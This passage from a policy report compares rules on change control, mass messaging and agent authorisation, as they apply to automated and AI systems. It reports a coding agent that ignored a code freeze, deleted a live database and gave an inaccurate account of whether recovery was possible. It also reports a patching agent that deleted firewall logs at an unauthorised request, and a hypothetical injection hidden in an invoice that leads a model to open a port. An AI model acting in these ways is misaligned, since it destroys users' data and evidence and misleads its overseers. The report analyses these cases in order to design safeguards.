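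### A baseline that went out of date

The version now in force, CIP-010-4, uses a baseline of five items: the operating system or firmware, installed software, custom software, open ports and security patches. A company must authorise changes to these items and update the baseline within 30 days. This approach suits a server that stays in one place and runs the same programs for years.

It does not suit virtualisation, in which many software machines share the same hardware. An application may now run in a container, a sealed package that starts on whichever server has room and is removed when its work is done. A virtual machine may be switched off for months and install its missing patches when it next starts. NERC's *Technical Rationale and Justification for Reliability Standard CIP-010-5* (2024) explains that such software may never be "installed" on a particular server, so a list of installed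 software can miss it. The five items also left out important settings, such as those that isolate virtual machines from each other on shared hardware.

NERC's drafters considered a longer list but rejected it because someone would have to keep updating it. CIP-010-5 drops the required baseline and instead covers changes that "alter the behavior of one or more cyber security controls". The rule covers a new policy on password length but not a user's new password. It also covers changes to firewall rules if the company relies on the firewall to meet the security standards.

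A rule that regulates verbs, as Casey and Lemley advise, can still become outdated if its nouns do. CIP-010 regulated changes from the start, but its drafters described the thing being changed in terms of the computers they knew, and a new architecture made that description obsolete. NERC began the drafting project in 2016 and sent the new standards to FERC in 2024. FERC approved them in March 2026, and they become mandatory in 2028, according to the Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026). The package also needed four new definitions and 18 revised ones.

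The new wording also gives companies more discretion, because each company defines which controls count. Companies currently have to apply for an exception when equipment cannot meet a requirement, and NERC also proposed letting them decide for themselves. FERC accepted the simpler process but objected that regulators would not know how many exceptions companies were using unless an audit happened to find them. It ordered NERC to write clear criteria, require companies to report each exception, and send FERC combined figures every year without publishing any company's details. New York's hiring law requires no such reporting, which is partly why outsiders cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is breaking the law.

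The standards remain difficult to apply to cloud computing. According to an article on Energy Central, a website for the power industry, they never mention the cloud, but some of their requirements apply to each device individually. A cloud provider could not supply the evidence a grid company would need for each device. The equipment maker GE Vernova asked FERC to address the cloud in its 2026 order, but FERC replied that the matter was outside the scope of the case.

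In a January 2026 roadmap, NERC (2026) found that most of the technology used to generate, transmit and balance electricity now falls outside the medium- and high-impact categories. This is partly because there are more and more small installations, such as solar farms. Each may be too small to matter much alone, but the grid depends on them together. A threshold based on the importance of one site does not account for this risk, just as a limit on each household's transfers would not prevent a bank run. FERC has responded by approving stronger protections for low-impact systems in a separate standard, CIP-003-11, which FERC (2026) says should reduce the risk of compromise. It did not extend CIP-010 to those systems.

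### The EU's NIS2 Directive

The EU's main cybersecurity law, the NIS2 Directive, applies to organisations based on their sector and size, including most medium-sized and large organisations in energy, transport, health and drinking water. Each member state applies it through its own legislation. Article 21 requires "appropriate and proportionate" security measures, including backups, access control and secure maintenance of computer systems. Organisations must also send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident.

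A 2024 implementing regulation sets out change control step by step, which the directive does not, for certain digital businesses, including cloud providers, data centres and online marketplaces. They must document changes and, depending on the risk, test them first. If an emergency prevents them from following this procedure, they must record the result of the change and explain why. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act similarly requires banks to record, test, approve and verify changes to their systems.

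None of these duties depends on whether a person or software makes the change. NIS2's general wording also avoids the problem that NERC had with its baseline, since it contains no list of software that could go out of date, but it leaves more uncertainty about what is required. An auditor can ask a US grid company for the record that authorised a particular firewall change, whereas a European water supplier could argue that a less formal procedure was proportionate, and the regulator would have to show why it was not. Annex III of the EU AI Act will add duties for some AI safety components in utilities, but those apply to the AI system and not to each change it makes.

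### Official advice on AI in control systems

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and turbines. The guidance recommends different precautions for AI that gives advice than for AI that acts.

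If an AI system only recommends a change, such as replacing a worn pump, engineers can put the recommendation through their existing change process. If it controls equipment directly, problems can escalate before anyone notices. CISA and its partners therefore advise operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, set safety thresholds and keep a way to return to ordinary automation or manual control. They also want logs to identify the AI separately from human users and other machines. Otherwise, if an AI agent used an engineer's account to open a firewall port, an investigator could not tell from the log whether the engineer or the agent had done it.

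A second guide, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), came out in May with co-authors from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. It is stricter, advising organisations to use agentic AI only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". The agencies also note that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, which suggests that many organisations already use them for riskier tasks than the guide advises.

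In one of the guide's examples, an agent that installs security patches has permission to alter files across a company's devices. An employee outside the IT department asks it to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its permissions allow it to, although the employee has no authority to delete anything. The deletion also destroys evidence that an investigator would need. To prevent this, the guide recommends keeping agents away from their own logs, checking permissions at every action and not only at the start, and barring agents from changing their own privileges.

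Neither guide is binding, so nobody can fine a utility merely for ignoring one, although a court might treat the guide as evidence of what a careful operator would have done. Both guides advise organisations to manage AI within their existing security frameworks. For a grid company, those include CIP-010, which is binding, but many other companies have only the frameworks they chose to adopt.

### California's SB 833

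California considered SB 833, a bill by Senator Jerry McNerney that chose which systems to regulate by both what they are and the importance of what they control. It would have required human oversight of any "covered AI system". According to the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 833* (2025), this meant AI or other automated decision software that an "operator" uses to run, supervise or control access to critical infrastructure. The bill counted infrastructure systems as critical if their loss or misuse would do serious damage. In his office's press release, *Senate Approves McNerney’s Bill to Ensure Human Oversight of AI*, McNerney described the bill as putting "a human in the loop".

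Only state agencies counted as "operators" under the bill, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 833* (2025), so it would have covered the state's own aqueducts but not a city's water company or a private power company. Amendments in July 2025 also weakened the bill, removing "adverse event reporting" from its title and leaving human oversight, as shown in GovBuddy's *SB 833*.

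SB 833 passed the Senate by 37 votes to 0 and its first Assembly committee by 15 to 0, but the Appropriations Committee held it on 13 August 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 833*. SB 1106 was also held that day. McNerney had introduced another bill, SB 1011, in February. DiFeliciantonio (2026) reported in *California lawmaker is trying again on AI in infrastructure* that it would require human oversight when electricity and gas utilities use AI for high-risk decisions. The bill would cover private utilities but not water suppliers.

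Neither bill would have covered an ordinary script that made the same dangerous change. Both also focused on oversight of the AI system, whereas CIP-010 requires evidence about the change itself. Under SB 833, an agency could have appointed a trained supervisor without being able to show that anyone had tested a particular firewall setting.

### The Replit deletion

The Replit incident of July 2025 shows how little of this applies to an ordinary company. Jason Lemkin, who founded a community for software businesses, was trying out Replit's coding agent on a project with a live database. He had declared a "code and action freeze", an instruction to change nothing, but the agent deleted the database. Fortune, quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, reported the loss of data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

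The freeze was a form of change control, but it existed only as an instruction to the model. The agent still had permission to delete the live data, and no separate program blocked the command. When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent's replies said it had panicked and ignored his instructions. The model generates such replies after the event, so they are a poor substitute for a log. The agent also told him that he could not restore the data, but he then recovered it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones.

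Under a rule like CIP-010, Lemkin's company would have needed a record authorising the change, and the agent had none. But no general US law requires an ordinary company to control changes to its systems. Auditors examine change controls over publicly listed companies' financial systems, and the payment card industry imposes similar requirements by contract, but a small company's customer database may fall under neither. Computer-access law mainly targets people who enter systems without permission, and Lemkin had given the agent access. His remaining protections were his contract with Replit and whatever permissions the software enforced.

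### Should the duty cover ordinary companies?

A full grid-style duty would be far too expensive for most companies. FERC estimated that updating documents for ten revised standards would take each affected organisation 577 hours and cost about $49,000, spread over three years. That estimate covers only paperwork, in organisations that already have compliance staff, and excludes building a test environment or reviewing the changes. At a five-person software company, the paperwork would take one employee more than three months of full-time work.

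Regulators also have less reason to intervene when a company harms only itself. If Lemkin had lost only his own notes, he would have had every reason to be more careful next time, and the law would have added little. The case for regulation is stronger when outsiders depend on a system and cannot see how its owner manages it. Patients cannot check whether a clinic's booking system has a backup, and if the clinic loses their records, they suffer part of the harm.

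A more modest duty could begin when a system holds records on, say, 10,000 people outside the company. Its owner would have to keep test and live systems separate, log changes, and keep a backup that the account making the changes cannot delete. Many cloud services already offer these features, so a typical company's main cost would be setting them up. The duty would cover changes made by a careless employee as well as those made by an agent. It would have prevented most of the possible harm in the Replit case without anyone having to decide whether Replit's product was an agent.

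Such a threshold would still be crude, because a database of 9,000 cancer patients matters more than one of 50,000 newsletter subscribers. A legislature would probably need a lower number for sensitive records. A backup also cannot undo a leak. If an agent makes a private database public for an hour, restoring the old setting does not delete any copies that strangers made.

### When changes come faster than people can review them

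Change control assumes that someone has time to consider each change. If a system makes *c* changes an hour and a proper review takes *m* minutes, the company needs at least

*c* × *m* / 60

reviewers working without a break. With ten-minute reviews, one person can handle six changes an hour. An agent that makes one change a minute needs ten reviewers, and one that makes a change every second needs 600. A company that employs fewer must slow the agent down, let a queue build up or allow people to approve changes they haven't read. The May 2026 guide acknowledges that agents can outpace human monitoring.

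CIP-010-5 lets people avoid this by approving a class of changes in advance. Its examples of acceptable evidence include "change records authorizing systems to automate changes". This works well for a program that installs patches from an approved list, because the person who signs the record knows what the program will do. NERC had technologies like that in mind, such as systems that check and patch a virtual machine before letting it join the network.

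With a language model, the same record could set almost no limits. "The agent may adjust the firewall to keep services running" would authorise nearly any change, including one that lets an attacker in. A meaningful authorisation would list the ports the agent may open, limit the number of changes per hour and expire after a few weeks. A program outside the model would enforce those limits. CIP-010-5 does not say how narrow an authorisation must be. Auditors could object to a very broad one, but a clearer standard would settle the question before an incident occurs.

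Emergencies create another loophole. The standard does not require authorisation before a change, because its drafters did not want to penalise a company for acting quickly to keep the grid running. Someone must still authorise an emergency change afterwards. That is sensible for an agent that blocks an attack overnight, but a company that treated all its agent's changes as emergencies would approve them only after they had been made.

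The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest that several agents approve moderate-risk actions and that a person also approve high-risk ones. Several agents can keep up with the pace of changes, but they may all miss the same mistake if they run on the same model. Conventional checks are more dependable where they are possible. For example, after every firewall change, a program can test whether an outside computer can reach the pumps, and restore the previous settings if it can.

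Human approval is most useful for changes that are rare, serious and hard to undo. For other changes, limits on permissions and a tested rollback procedure probably help more. The 35-day monitoring interval in CIP-010-5 also looks too long for agents, because a system that makes one change a minute would make 50,400 changes in that time.

### The firewall change in the four builds

Electricity and water have different rules, so the utility's obligations depend on what it supplies and where. NERC's standards do not cover water. In the United States, a 2018 federal law requires water systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including risks to their computers, and to prepare emergency plans, but it does not require change control. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency told states to examine cybersecurity when they inspect water systems, then withdrew the instruction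 after several states and water associations sued. WaterISAC, the water sector's information-sharing centre, passed the official advice on to water companies in *CISA and Partners Publish Guidance on the Principles for the Secure Integration* (2025).

The table's first row covers a hypothetical case in which the firewall protects a medium-impact grid system instead of a water network. The NIS2 row covers a water supplier large enough for the directive to apply.

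| Rule | Build A: model in a loop | Build B: fixed program | Build C: chain of narrow programs | Build D: loop with approval clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIP-010-5, grid company | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| US federal water law | No change-control duty | No change-control duty | No change-control duty | No change-control duty |
| EU NIS2 Directive | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
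| May 2026 advice on agentic AI | Covered | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Covered |

Of the four, only the advice distinguishes between the builds, because only the advice concerns agents. Under CIP-010-5, the builds differ in how the company would show it had complied. In build A, the company would need either a person's approval for this change or an advance authorisation that covers it. If instructions hidden in an invoice led the model to open a port that the authorisation did not list, the change would be unauthorised, and a program enforcing the list could block it.

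In build B, the company could authorise the program in advance to unblock any connection that the model labels "safe". Which connections get in would then depend on the model's label, so the authorisation should also list connections that the program must never unblock. In build C, the grid company keeps the duty even if three other firms run the programs, and it would need contracts that require those firms to give it their records.

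In build D, the clerk's click could count as authorisation if the company's written procedure allows it, even if she clicked without reading. But the company must also verify that the firewall's protections still work after the change, and her click is not evidence that they do. An automatic test would provide that evidence, and its result wouldn't depend on whether she had been paying attention.

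## Mass communications

A text message can't be taken back once customers have read it, so rules on mass messaging have to work before the messages go out. The US Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 tries to do this by requiring the recipient's consent before a caller phones a mobile using an "automatic telephone dialing system", which is a type of equipment, or an "artificial or prerecorded voice", which is a type of sound. Congress chose both criteria at the same time to deal with the same nuisance, so their later histories make an unusually fair comparison.

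### The autodialer

The act defines an automatic telephone dialing system, or autodialer, as equipment that can store or produce phone numbers using a "random or sequential number generator" and then dial them. This definition fits the telemarketing machines of 1991, which might call 555-0101 and then 555-0102 without anyone knowing whose numbers they were. In *Soliman v. Subway Franchisee Advert. Fund Tr., Ltd* (2024), the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit said Congress worried that such machines would call hospitals and police stations, or occupy every line of a business with sequential numbers.

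Telemarketers then moved to customer lists. A "predictive dialer" takes numbers from a database and times its calls so that a salesperson is free when someone answers. In 2003 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telephone networks, decided that predictive dialers were autodialers too. In 2015 it interpreted the term so broadly that an ordinary smartphone could qualify, and an appeals court set aside that interpretation in 2018.

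The Supreme Court settled the argument in *Facebook, Inc. v. Duguid* (2021). Facebook had sent Noah Duguid texts warning of logins to an account linked to his number, although he had no account. Its system automatically texted stored numbers but did not generate numbers. The Court unanimously held that, in the definition of an autodialer, "using a random or sequential number generator" applies to "store" as well as "produce", so equipment that merely stores and dials numbers is not an autodialer. Shanor's *Supreme Court sides with Facebook in narrowing the federal robocall ban* describes the equipment still covered as obsolescent.

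The Court had a good reason for its reading, since the alternative would have covered almost every modern mobile phone. But the Court's reading covered almost no current equipment, and neither reading had much to do with whether calls were unwanted.

### The texts that escaped

Marina Soliman had signed up for offers from the sandwich chain Subway. In December 2016 she received a text about free potato chips, replied "STOP", and got an automatic confirmation that she would receive no more. Four days later Subway texted her again. She argued that its system was an autodialer because it used a number generator to decide the order in which it texted people on its list. The Second Circuit disagreed, holding that the generator must create the telephone numbers. Three other appeals courts had reached similar conclusions. Her "STOP" was irrelevant to this claim because the act requires consent only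 when one of its triggers applies.

A system can also fall outside the definition because a person clicks to send each message. In *P2P Alliance Petition for Clarification* (2020), the FCC considered platforms on which someone sends each text by hand, often from a prepared script. It ruled that equipment's status as an autodialer depends on whether it can dial random or sequential numbers without human intervention, not on how many texts it sends. Consumer groups had objected that the person's involvement was "so vanishingly small as to be meaningless". The FCC replied that callers who dial manually are not evading the act, because it does not cover them.

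In May 2026 Joe Shields asked the FCC to treat a system as an autodialer if a "perfunctory human being" only clicks "send" to transmit thousands of texts an hour. The FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026) invited replies until 19 October. Even if the FCC agrees with Shields, a click-to-send system that uses a stored list would probably still not count as an autodialer under *Duguid*.

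Florida tried to write a better definition in its 2021 law on sales calls, which covered automated systems for the "selection or dialing" of numbers, including systems that text from a list. After many lawsuits, the legislature changed "or" to "and" in 2023, so a company can now argue that a system is exempt if a person either selects or dials the numbers.

Some protections apply regardless of the equipment a caller uses. The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026) explains that companies generally may not make advertising calls to mobile numbers on the National Do Not Call Registry, even if a person dials, unless the recipient has consented or already does business with them. The rule depends on the purpose of the call and the recipient's choice, so replacing a dialer does not change whether it applies.

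### From recordings to AI voices

Duguid warned the justices that a narrow definition would unleash a "torrent of robocalls". They answered that the separate ban on artificial and prerecorded voices would remain, according to the Constitutional Law Reporter's *US Supreme Court Sides with Facebook in TCPA Case*. That ban proved useful three years later, in January 2024, when New Hampshire voters received calls imitating President Biden's voice and urging them not to vote in the state's primary. Within weeks, the FCC ruled unanimously that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under the act.

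The FCC did not need to define AI. Troutman Pepper Locke's *FCC Rules AI-Generated Voices Fall Under TCPA Restrictions* reports that the agency had already suggested the ban covered voice cloning because the technology "artificially simulates a human voice". A recording, a 1990s speech synthesiser and a language model with a cloned voice all meet the same test. The penalties in the New Hampshire case, however, came from caller ID rules. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million for failing to verify them properly, and the FCC fined the consultant behind them $6 million for displaying a false number.

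The Telephone Consumer Protection Act's rule on artificial voices requires someone to tell a machine from a person. Recipients may not hear the difference, so an investigator may need the caller's records. The Congressional Research Service suggests that a call with a cloned voice is not legally a robocall unless the scammer also uses an autodialer. But the act covers calls that use an autodialer "or" an artificial voice, so an artificial voice is enough.

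The trigger can also cover harmless calls. An agent that phones a plumber's mobile to book a repair uses an artificial voice, even if it makes only one call a year. The act's treatment of consent solves most of this problem. Since 1992 the FCC has treated people who knowingly give out a number for some purpose as having agreed to calls for that purpose, so a plumber who advertises a number has probably agreed to calls about repairs.

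The trigger's main weakness is that it does not cover text messages. Soliman also argued that Subway's message used an artificial voice, but the Second Circuit held that a "voice" has to be audible. The rule still applied after the way machines produce speech had changed completely, but not after advertisers switched from speech to text.

### Courts and the FCC since 2025

The Supreme Court weakened the FCC's power to settle such questions in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025). A chiropractic practice had sued over unsolicited fax advertisements, and the FCC had ruled that the act did not cover faxes received through an online service instead of a "telephone facsimile machine". The Court held 6–3 that district courts hearing such lawsuits must interpret the act themselves, giving the agency's view respectful consideration without being bound by it.

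The ruling on AI voices is therefore no longer binding in private lawsuits, though courts are fairly unlikely to reject it because "artificial voice" plainly describes a synthetic voice. JD Supra's *Dialing Back FCC’s Rule on Written Consent Requirement for Telemarketing Robocalls* reports that the Fifth Circuit and a federal court in Maryland have rejected another FCC interpretation, which required written consent for automated sales calls, and held that oral consent is enough. Even the meaning of a plain word like "call" can become uncertain when people start communicating in a new way. In July 2025 a court in Illinois held that a text message is not a "telephone call" under the provision that lets people sue over Do Not Call violations, and other courts have disagreed.

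The FCC has also considered regulating AI calls as a separate category. In August 2024 it proposed that callers disclose their use of AI when they ask for consent and again during each AI-generated call (FCC, 2024). Its definition of an AI-generated call included texts and named techniques such as machine learning and large language models. The Congressional Research Service's May 2026 review lists no final rule based on this proposal. A bill before Congress, the QUIET Act, would require disclosure when a robocall uses AI to imitate a human.

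More recent proposals mostly concern calls in general. The FCC (2025) sought comment in October on identifying calls from abroad and removing outdated requirements. The FCC's draft order *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026) would let companies apply a "stop" request to only one category of informational message. A customer who stopped payment reminders would still receive fraud alerts.

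### Enforcing the telephone act

The FCC, state attorneys general and private individuals can all enforce parts of the act. Individuals can claim $500 for each unlawful call, or up to $1,500 if the violation was deliberate, which makes class actions a serious threat to companies with assets. Government fines are less of a threat because the FCC cannot go to court to collect them, so it refers unpaid fines to the Justice Department. The Congressional Research Service found that the department actively pursued only two of the nine cases referred between January 2018 and November 2023.

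Pressure on gatekeepers is more direct. Phone companies that carry voice calls must describe their precautions against illegal calls in the FCC's Robocall Mitigation Database, and other companies must refuse traffic from any company that the FCC removes. The FCC removed nearly 1,400 companies in August 2025, and in July 2026 it proposed stricter rules for the database (FCC, 2026). This system applies regardless of how the caller's software chooses numbers or produces a voice, but there is no equivalent for texts.

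It is hard to tell how much any of these rules has achieved. Americans received about 4.2 billion robocalls in April 2026, but that total includes appointment reminders and other lawful calls. Automated texts rose from an average of 7.3 billion a month in 2021 to 19.2 billion in December 2023, according to the blocking company Robokiller. The rise followed the Court's April 2021 decision in *Duguid*, but tighter controls on voice calls in the same period may have driven fraudsters to texts, and fraudsters were unlikely to respect a broader definition anyway.

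### California's bot law

California's bot disclosure law, in force since July 2019, defines a bot as an automated online account where "all or substantially all" of the actions or posts are not the result of a person. The law prohibits using a bot to communicate with someone in California with the intent to mislead them about its artificial identity and deceive them in order to encourage a purchase or influence a vote. A person who clearly discloses that the account is a bot is not liable.

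The definition depends on the proportion of an account's posts that are automated, but the law doesn't specify how large "substantially all" is. If software writes 95 of an account's 100 posts and an employee writes the rest, the account is probably a bot, but it probably isn't if software writes only 60, although those 60 could mislead just as many people. It is also unclear whether a post drafted by software is the result of a person if someone clicks to approve it. Only the account's owner and perhaps the platform can find out whether a person or software wrote each post.

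The requirement of deceptive intent limits the law more than the definition does. It protects harmless joke accounts, but it also means prosecutors must prove that the owner intended to deceive. The law has no enforcement agency of its own and does not expressly let recipients sue, so enforcement depends mainly on California's general unfair competition law. There is little public evidence that the law has changed how anyone uses bots.

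### Article 50 and agents that talk to people

Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that those people know they are dealing with AI. It has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (July 2026) explain that interaction means a two-way exchange. A chatbot qualifies, but a spam filter does not. A fixed out-of-office reply is also excluded, because it isn't AI.

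The guidelines cover agents that can interact with the people instructing them or with others, for example while making bookings or negotiating contracts. A provider that cannot predict whether its agent will interact with people should design and instruct it to identify itself whenever such contact is reasonably likely. A provider that uses several agents still has this duty if one of them deals with a person. The duty depends on contact with people rather than on how the system plans, so it is more durable than most definitions of an agent.

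The European Commission also wants an agent to disclose whom it acts for. This would be very useful to someone who receives a strange offer, but Article 50(1) mentions only disclosing that people are interacting with AI. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and a court could decide that they add a duty the legislature did not create.

The guidelines treat human approval more carefully than the FCC's 2020 ruling does. A company need not disclose AI drafts that its staff have "properly reviewed" and sent, if the staff are the main participants in the conversation. But the possibility of human review does not remove the duty to disclose. The EU test therefore depends on what the reviewer does, which is better in principle but hard for outsiders to check.

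Article 50 also imposes duties triggered by content. Providers must put machine-readable marks on AI-generated text, images, audio and video. Companies that publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must label it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. That review must be substantive, according to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update*.

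National market surveillance authorities enforce these duties. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Mishcon de Reya, *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers*, 2026). After four months, it is too early to know whether disclosure reduces deception. People may also stop noticing the disclosures, which the guidelines call "banner blindness".

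### Gmail's threshold and carriers' registration

Companies that run email services have adopted rules that depend on volume. Google treats anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages to personal Gmail accounts within 24 hours as a bulk sender, counting all messages from the same main internet domain together. A sender that reaches the threshold once remains a bulk sender permanently. Since February 2024, bulk senders have had to prove that their email comes from the domain it names. They must also offer one-click unsubscribing from marketing messages and keep spam complaints below 0.3 percent, or fewer than 150 complaints per 50,000 emails.

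Google enforces the rule by delaying or rejecting email, without having to find the sender or prove intent. It reported that Gmail users received 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a 65 percent drop. This is better evidence of compliance than exists for the California law, but the figure is Google's own, and an authenticated email can still be fraudulent.

US phone carriers require businesses to register before they send texts from ordinary ten-digit numbers. A business gives its legal name, tax number and reason for texting, and carriers may block unregistered messages. The industry's principles apply whenever an organisation communicates with consumers, so they cover click-to-send platforms, which the FCC's ruling exempted. Carriers also limit volume. T-Mobile's daily limit for a registered brand can be as low as 2,000 messages, depending on the company's score when the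 industry's registry vets it.

The FCC requires this vetting for voice calls but has only encouraged it for texts, so carriers could relax it for texts without breaking any FCC rule. Robokiller's monthly figures cannot show whether registration worked, because they end in 2023, the year large messaging companies began blocking unregistered texts. Messages sent through WhatsApp or iMessage bypass the registration system.

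### The free speech objection

Unlike most laws on payments and firewalls, laws on messages face the objection that they restrict speech. Under the First Amendment, US courts are most suspicious of laws that treat messages differently because of their content. In 2015 Congress exempted calls to collect debts owed to the federal government from the telephone act's restrictions. The Supreme Court struck down the exemption in *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020) because it favoured calls on one subject, but kept the general ban.

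In August 2026 Club for Growth, a conservative political group, asked the FCC for another exemption, which would allow non-commercial political calls to mobile phones to use artificial voices, including AI voices, without the recipient's consent. Political speech has the strongest constitutional protection, and a small campaign may not be able to afford human callers. But an exemption for political calls would favour one subject, much as the debt exemption did. A general consent rule is easier to defend, because campaigns can still have people phone voters.

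Disclosure rules raise a different problem because they compel people to speak. The Supreme Court has protected anonymous political leaflets, and someone who uses software to post political opinions might claim similar protection. An early version of California's bot bill would have made platforms investigate and remove reported bots. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that people could use false reports to silence human opponents, and legislators dropped that part. The final law applies only to bots used with intent to deceive, which makes it easier to defend in court but harder to enforce.

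A volume threshold applies whatever a message says, so a government could defend it more easily than a rule about content. It could still go too far. If carriers had to delay large mailings for a day, a campaign could not correct a false rumour on the morning of an election. Google and the carriers are private companies, so the First Amendment does not limit their rules. They can therefore change their rules quickly, but senders have little recourse. When the Republican National Committee sued Google for sending its fundraising emails to spam folders, a federal judge dismissed the case.

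### Many small accounts

A sender can stay below Gmail's threshold by using more domains. With eleven, it could send 50,000 emails in a day, about 4,545 from each. Each domain costs a few dollars a year, and an agent could register them, write a slightly different message for each and stop using any that attracted complaints.

Texting has a similar loophole. Registering businesses does not stop a sender who uses many SIM cards, because each card looks like an ordinary customer. In September 2025 the US Secret Service announced that it had found more than 100,000 SIM cards in devices around New York. If each card sent only ten texts a day, which is normal for a person, together they would send a million a day.

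When companies are honest, registering with carriers helps to count all of a principal's messages together, since T-Mobile applies its limit to the brand rather than to each telephone number. To catch dishonest senders, the gatekeeper has to look for signs that accounts belong together, such as the same web link in every message or thousands of phones that never leave one building. This means monitoring customers more closely, and a service with end-to-end encryption cannot read the links.

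Some groups of small accounts belong to different people. If 10,000 residents each ask an agent to email the council about a planned road, the council may receive all the messages in one morning, but nobody has evaded a limit. A rule that combined the residents' accounts would silence a genuine campaign. The council could instead group similar messages and answer them together, which would deal with the volume without deciding who may speak.

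### The 50,000 texts in the four builds

The water utility keeps a list of phone numbers that customers gave it, and texts them at those numbers. The table applies each trigger to those texts, except in the second row, where the utility instead phones customers with a synthetic voice. Gmail's rule covers only email, but the utility would be a bulk sender in every build if it emailed 50,000 Gmail users from its own domain.

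| Trigger | Build A: model in a loop | Build B: fixed program | Build C: chain of narrow programs | Build D: loop with approval clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US autodialer definition | Probably not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Probably not covered |
| US artificial voice, if the utility phones | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| California bot law | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
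| EU duty to disclose AI interaction | Covered if customers can reply to it | Not covered | Not covered | Covered if customers can reply to it, unless a person properly reviews the messages |
| EU duty to mark AI-generated text | Covered | Covered | Covered if a program in the chain generates the text | Covered |
| US carriers' registration | Covered | Covered | Covered if the messaging firms register the utility | Covered |

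The autodialer definition does not cover the texts because no build generates telephone numbers. Builds A and D leave a small doubt, since the definition includes equipment with the "capacity" to generate them. If the utility let its agent write and run code, a lawyer could argue that the agent had that capacity. Courts that refused to treat every smartphone as an autodialer would probably reject that argument.

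If the utility phoned its customers, the artificial voice trigger would cover every build, including build D, because the voice is artificial even when a clerk clicks "call". The calls could still be lawful, since customers who gave the utility their numbers have probably agreed to calls about their water supply.

California's law does not cover the messages because they are ordinary texts, not posts from an online account, and the utility is not deceiving anyone to make a sale or win a vote. If the utility instead used a social media account to sell repair plans and pretended that the account was a person, the account would probably count as a bot in builds A, B and C. In build D, however, the utility could argue that each post resulted from the clerk's click.

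The EU's disclosure duty treats the two builds differently, depending on whether customers can converse with the AI. In build B, the model drafts one message and receives no reply. If customers can reply to the agent in build A, they need to know that they are talking to an AI, so the difference is justified. The duty to mark AI-generated text depends on the text itself, so it treats the builds much more alike. But it helps customers very little, because they cannot see a machine-readable mark and a plain text message has hardly any room for one.

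Carriers' registration covers all four builds because the utility is an organisation texting consumers, whether software or a clerk sends the messages. In build C, a carrier could add up the utility's messages only if the messaging firms registered the utility as the sender, and not just themselves. Registration would identify the utility if the texts gave the wrong advice about drinking water, but it would not make anyone check the advice before 50,000 people read it.

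## Acting through a user's account: access, identity and responsibility

Registration with phone carriers identifies the business that sent a text, but it does not prove that the business told its software to send it. A rule that holds a principal responsible for an action needs that proof. The proof is hardest to get when an agent signs in to its user's account, because the shop or bank may see only activity that looks like the user's own.

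### The chain of proof

Suppose the water utility lets an agent order pump parts through the utility's account with an online shop. The agent may spend up to €2,000 per order until the end of June. In May the shop receives an order for €1,800 of valves, delivers them, and the utility refuses to pay. To settle the dispute, someone has to establish five facts:

1. Identity: the account belongs to the utility, and the order came from the utility's agent and not from an impostor.
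2. Authority: someone entitled to buy for the utility told the agent to order parts.
3. Limits: the authority covered this order, given its amount, goods and date.
4. Log: a record links this order to the agent and to that authority.
5. Revocation: the utility had not withdrawn the authority before the agent placed the order.

The chain can break at any point. A junior clerk with no authority to buy anything may have set up the agent. Or the utility may have withdrawn the agent's authority on Monday, but the shop accepted an order on Tuesday and didn't hear about the withdrawal until Wednesday. A sensible rule would make the utility pay for Tuesday's order, since only the utility could have told the shop sooner. None of this requires defining an AI agent, and a court would ask for the same five facts if an employee had used a company card.

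When an agent uses a shared password, the shop cannot tell it from the clerk, the password does not limit its spending, and the utility can revoke its access only by changing the password for everyone. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published a better method, OAuth 2.0, in 2012. With OAuth, the clerk signs in to the shop herself, sees what the agent is asking to do and approves it. The shop then gives the agent a token, a string of characters that works only for the approved purposes and usually expires. Later IETF standards let a program cancel a token (2013), record which program is acting for which user (2020), and attach details such as an amount and a payee (2023).

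These standards supply most of the chain when both sides use them, but they do not help a shop recognise an agent that arrives without a token. In 2025 the IETF set up a working group, Web Bot Auth, to develop ways for automated visitors to sign their requests cryptographically so that a website can check who operates them. The website would still have to find out which customer the operator is acting for.

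In February 2026, NIST's cybersecurity centre published a concept paper proposing a practical demonstration of how organisations could use existing standards such as OAuth to identify agents, authorise them and log their actions. NIST also launched a broader AI Agent Standards Initiative that month. NIST's guidance is voluntary, so a shop could ignore it and keep relying on passwords.

### The AI AGENT Act

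Senator Mark Warner of Virginia wants to make much of this chain compulsory on the largest platforms. *Warner Unveils Discussion Draft of Legislation to Create Innovative Market* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) explains that dominant platforms could otherwise block competing agents or steer users towards their own. Warner released the discussion draft on 29 June 2026. He introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee (U.S. Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026).

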